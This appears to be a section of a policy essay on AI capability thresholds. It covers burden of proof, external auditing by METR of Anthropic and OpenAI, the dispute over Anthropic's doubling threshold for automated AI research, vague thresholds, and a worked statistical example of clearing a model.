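Both strict versions produce many errors near the threshold. If the regulator had to show that the capability was present, a model with a true success rate of 55 percent would go without safeguards about 76 percent of the time, while a model with a true rate of 45 percent would almost never be put under unnecessary safeguards. If the developer had to show that the capability was absent, the 55 percent model would go without safeguards less than 1 percent of the time, but the 45 percent model would be put under unnecessary safeguards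 about 76 percent of the time.

The burden of proof matters even more when there is little or no evidence. If safeguards apply only once someone shows that a model has the capability, a developer that runs no tests has no duty to apply them, whereas a developer that must show the capability is absent has to test before it can avoid the safeguards. Developers control the models and usually know the most about them, which is a strong reason to put the burden on them for ordinary safeguards.

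The reason for making developers prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability is weaker when the consequence is a ban on release. A small developer might be unable to afford a large enough trial, and a ban costs far more than extra security. A regulator could require developers to prove the capability is absent if they want to avoid safeguards, but take on the burden of proving it is present when it wants to ban a release.

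### Who decides now

Developers usually make these decisions themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues do not think that is feasible yet.

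METR's level of access has varied widely in its recent work with Anthropic. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company and ran a few tests of its own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. For the November assessment of AI research, METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

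| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, plus METR's own tests over 10 business days | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| AI research assessment, November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

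Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now have broader access, similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

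METR has also tried comparing companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

Anthropic compared its METR evaluators to bank examiners who work inside a bank, but bank examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR took no payment for the November assessment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on companies for access. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would help, but someone also needs the authority to act on an auditor's findings. For now, the company decides whether it has crossed its threshold, even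 if embedded evaluators disagree.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress. The dispute over that threshold shows how this works in practice.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

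METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The criticism is fair, because nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its public wording, Anthropic treated a point estimate just below the threshold as conclusive, much as Florida had treated an IQ score of 71.

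METR's own assessment was also inconclusive. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has a roughly 40 percent chance of exceeding 2, which is enough to meet a standard of "plausible" but not one of "more likely than not".

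The estimate depended on the choice of method more than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless read the assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

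On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The word "expect" in its policy permits this reasoning, and a warning threshold is meant to prompt early action. This reasoning also let Anthropic accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August models had crossed it.

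A forecast is harder to check than an observation, especially when outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. A company that relies on a forecast should publish the probability it assigned to a doubling, the date by which it expects the doubling, and the evidence that would change its forecast.

The company that applies a threshold can also change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for both automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Updates can correct faults, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that when a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way around it. He argues that companies should honour their thresholds even then. That is the better rule for a model already under assessment. A company can propose a new threshold for later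 models, but it should finish assessing the current model under the old one.

### Thresholds too vague to test

Some thresholds are so loosely worded that no evidence could clearly show that a model has crossed them. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, one way to reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement is for AI to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep doing so for several months. The framework does not define a generation precisely or specify the number of months. Two honest evaluators could disagree by a factor of two about what counts as a generation and by several months about how long the pace must last.

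A more precise threshold does not always help, because it may be beyond what current tests can measure. For example, a company could promise to stop when its models reach a time horizon of two months of human work. But in May 2026 METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could then have tested a model against that threshold.

Courts apply vague standards too, such as "significant" limits in adaptive functioning. This works because an independent judge hears both sides and gives reasons, and the decision can be appealed. Vague wording is much more dangerous when the developer alone interprets it. If a capability is too poorly understood to set a numerical threshold, the policy should at least specify what evidence counts, who judges it and what happens if they cannot agree.

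### One model from raw scores to a decision

In a hypothetical example of how the steps fit together, a developer must show with 95 percent confidence that its model's success rate on dangerous laboratory tasks is below a threshold of 50 percent. The developer runs two tests, a current one with 130 tasks and one from 2024 with 100.

| Step | Current test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw result | 44 of 130, or 34 percent | 50 of 100, or 50 percent |
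| Discard 30 runs in which a tool crashed | 44 of 100, or 44 percent | 50 percent |
| Add 4 points for weak elicitation | 48 percent | 54 percent |
| Subtract 6 points because the 2024 tasks are easier | 48 percent | 48 percent |

If the policy allows developers to discard invalid runs, it has to define an invalid run in advance, or the developer could discard whichever results it disliked. Rerunning the 30 affected tasks would be better than discarding them. If that is impossible, the developer should check that the crashes did not mostly affect the hardest tasks, since dropping those would raise the score.

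**Allow for elicitation.** A second team improves the prompts and tools and estimates that this adds 4 points, with a standard error of 2.

The scale's date matters because older models that took both tests scored 6 points higher on the 2024 version. The 6-point correction also has a standard error of 2 points.

Both tests measure the same ability and now give the same result, so pooling them gives an estimate of 48 percent. The random error from 200 tasks is about 3.5 points. The elicitation error, which affects both tests, is 2 points, and the error from the date correction, which affects only half the tasks, is 1 point. The combined standard error is √(3.5² + 2² + 1²), or about 4.2 points.

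Under the guard band, the developer can clear the model only if the estimate is below about 43.1 percent, and a regulator could treat any estimate above 56.9 percent as showing that the model is over the threshold. An estimate of 48 percent falls between these limits and leaves a 32 percent chance that the model is over the threshold. The safeguards apply while the inquiry continues.

Expert red-teamers get some useful help from the model, which the reviewers judge twice as likely for a model over the line as for one under it. An uplift trial finds a small effect, which they judge a third as likely for a model over the line as for one under it. If the two results are independent, the odds that the model is over the line fall from 0.47 to 0.47 × 2 × 1/3, or 0.31, which is a probability of about 24 percent.

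The safeguards stay because the probability that the model has the capability is 24 percent, and the developer had to get it below 5 percent. To clear the model, the developer would have needed further evidence about nine times as likely for a model under the line as for one over it. If the regulator had instead had to show that the model more likely than not had the capability, the same evidence would have led to no safeguards.

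The "twice" and "a third" are expert judgments, so opposing experts will disagree again at this stage, but only over those two numbers, which each side can dispute openly.

A different order can change the result:

| Order | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The order above | 48 percent | Safeguards, after further evidence |
| Pool the raw scores and apply the guard band first | 41 percent | Cleared immediately |
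| Measure the elicitation gap before discarding the crashed runs | 58 percent | Treated as shown to be over the line |

In the second row, the developer pools 94 successes from 230 tasks. With that many tasks, the guard band starts at about 44.6 percent, so the model passes and nobody looks at the crashes or the weak elicitation.

In the third row, the second team compares its 48 percent on the working tasks with the raw 34 percent and reports an elicitation gap of 14 points. Most of that gap comes from the crashed tool. When the developer then discards the crashed runs and adds the 14 points, it corrects for the same fault twice, and both tests give 58 percent. A policy therefore has to set the order of the steps, as well as the threshold, before anyone sees a score.
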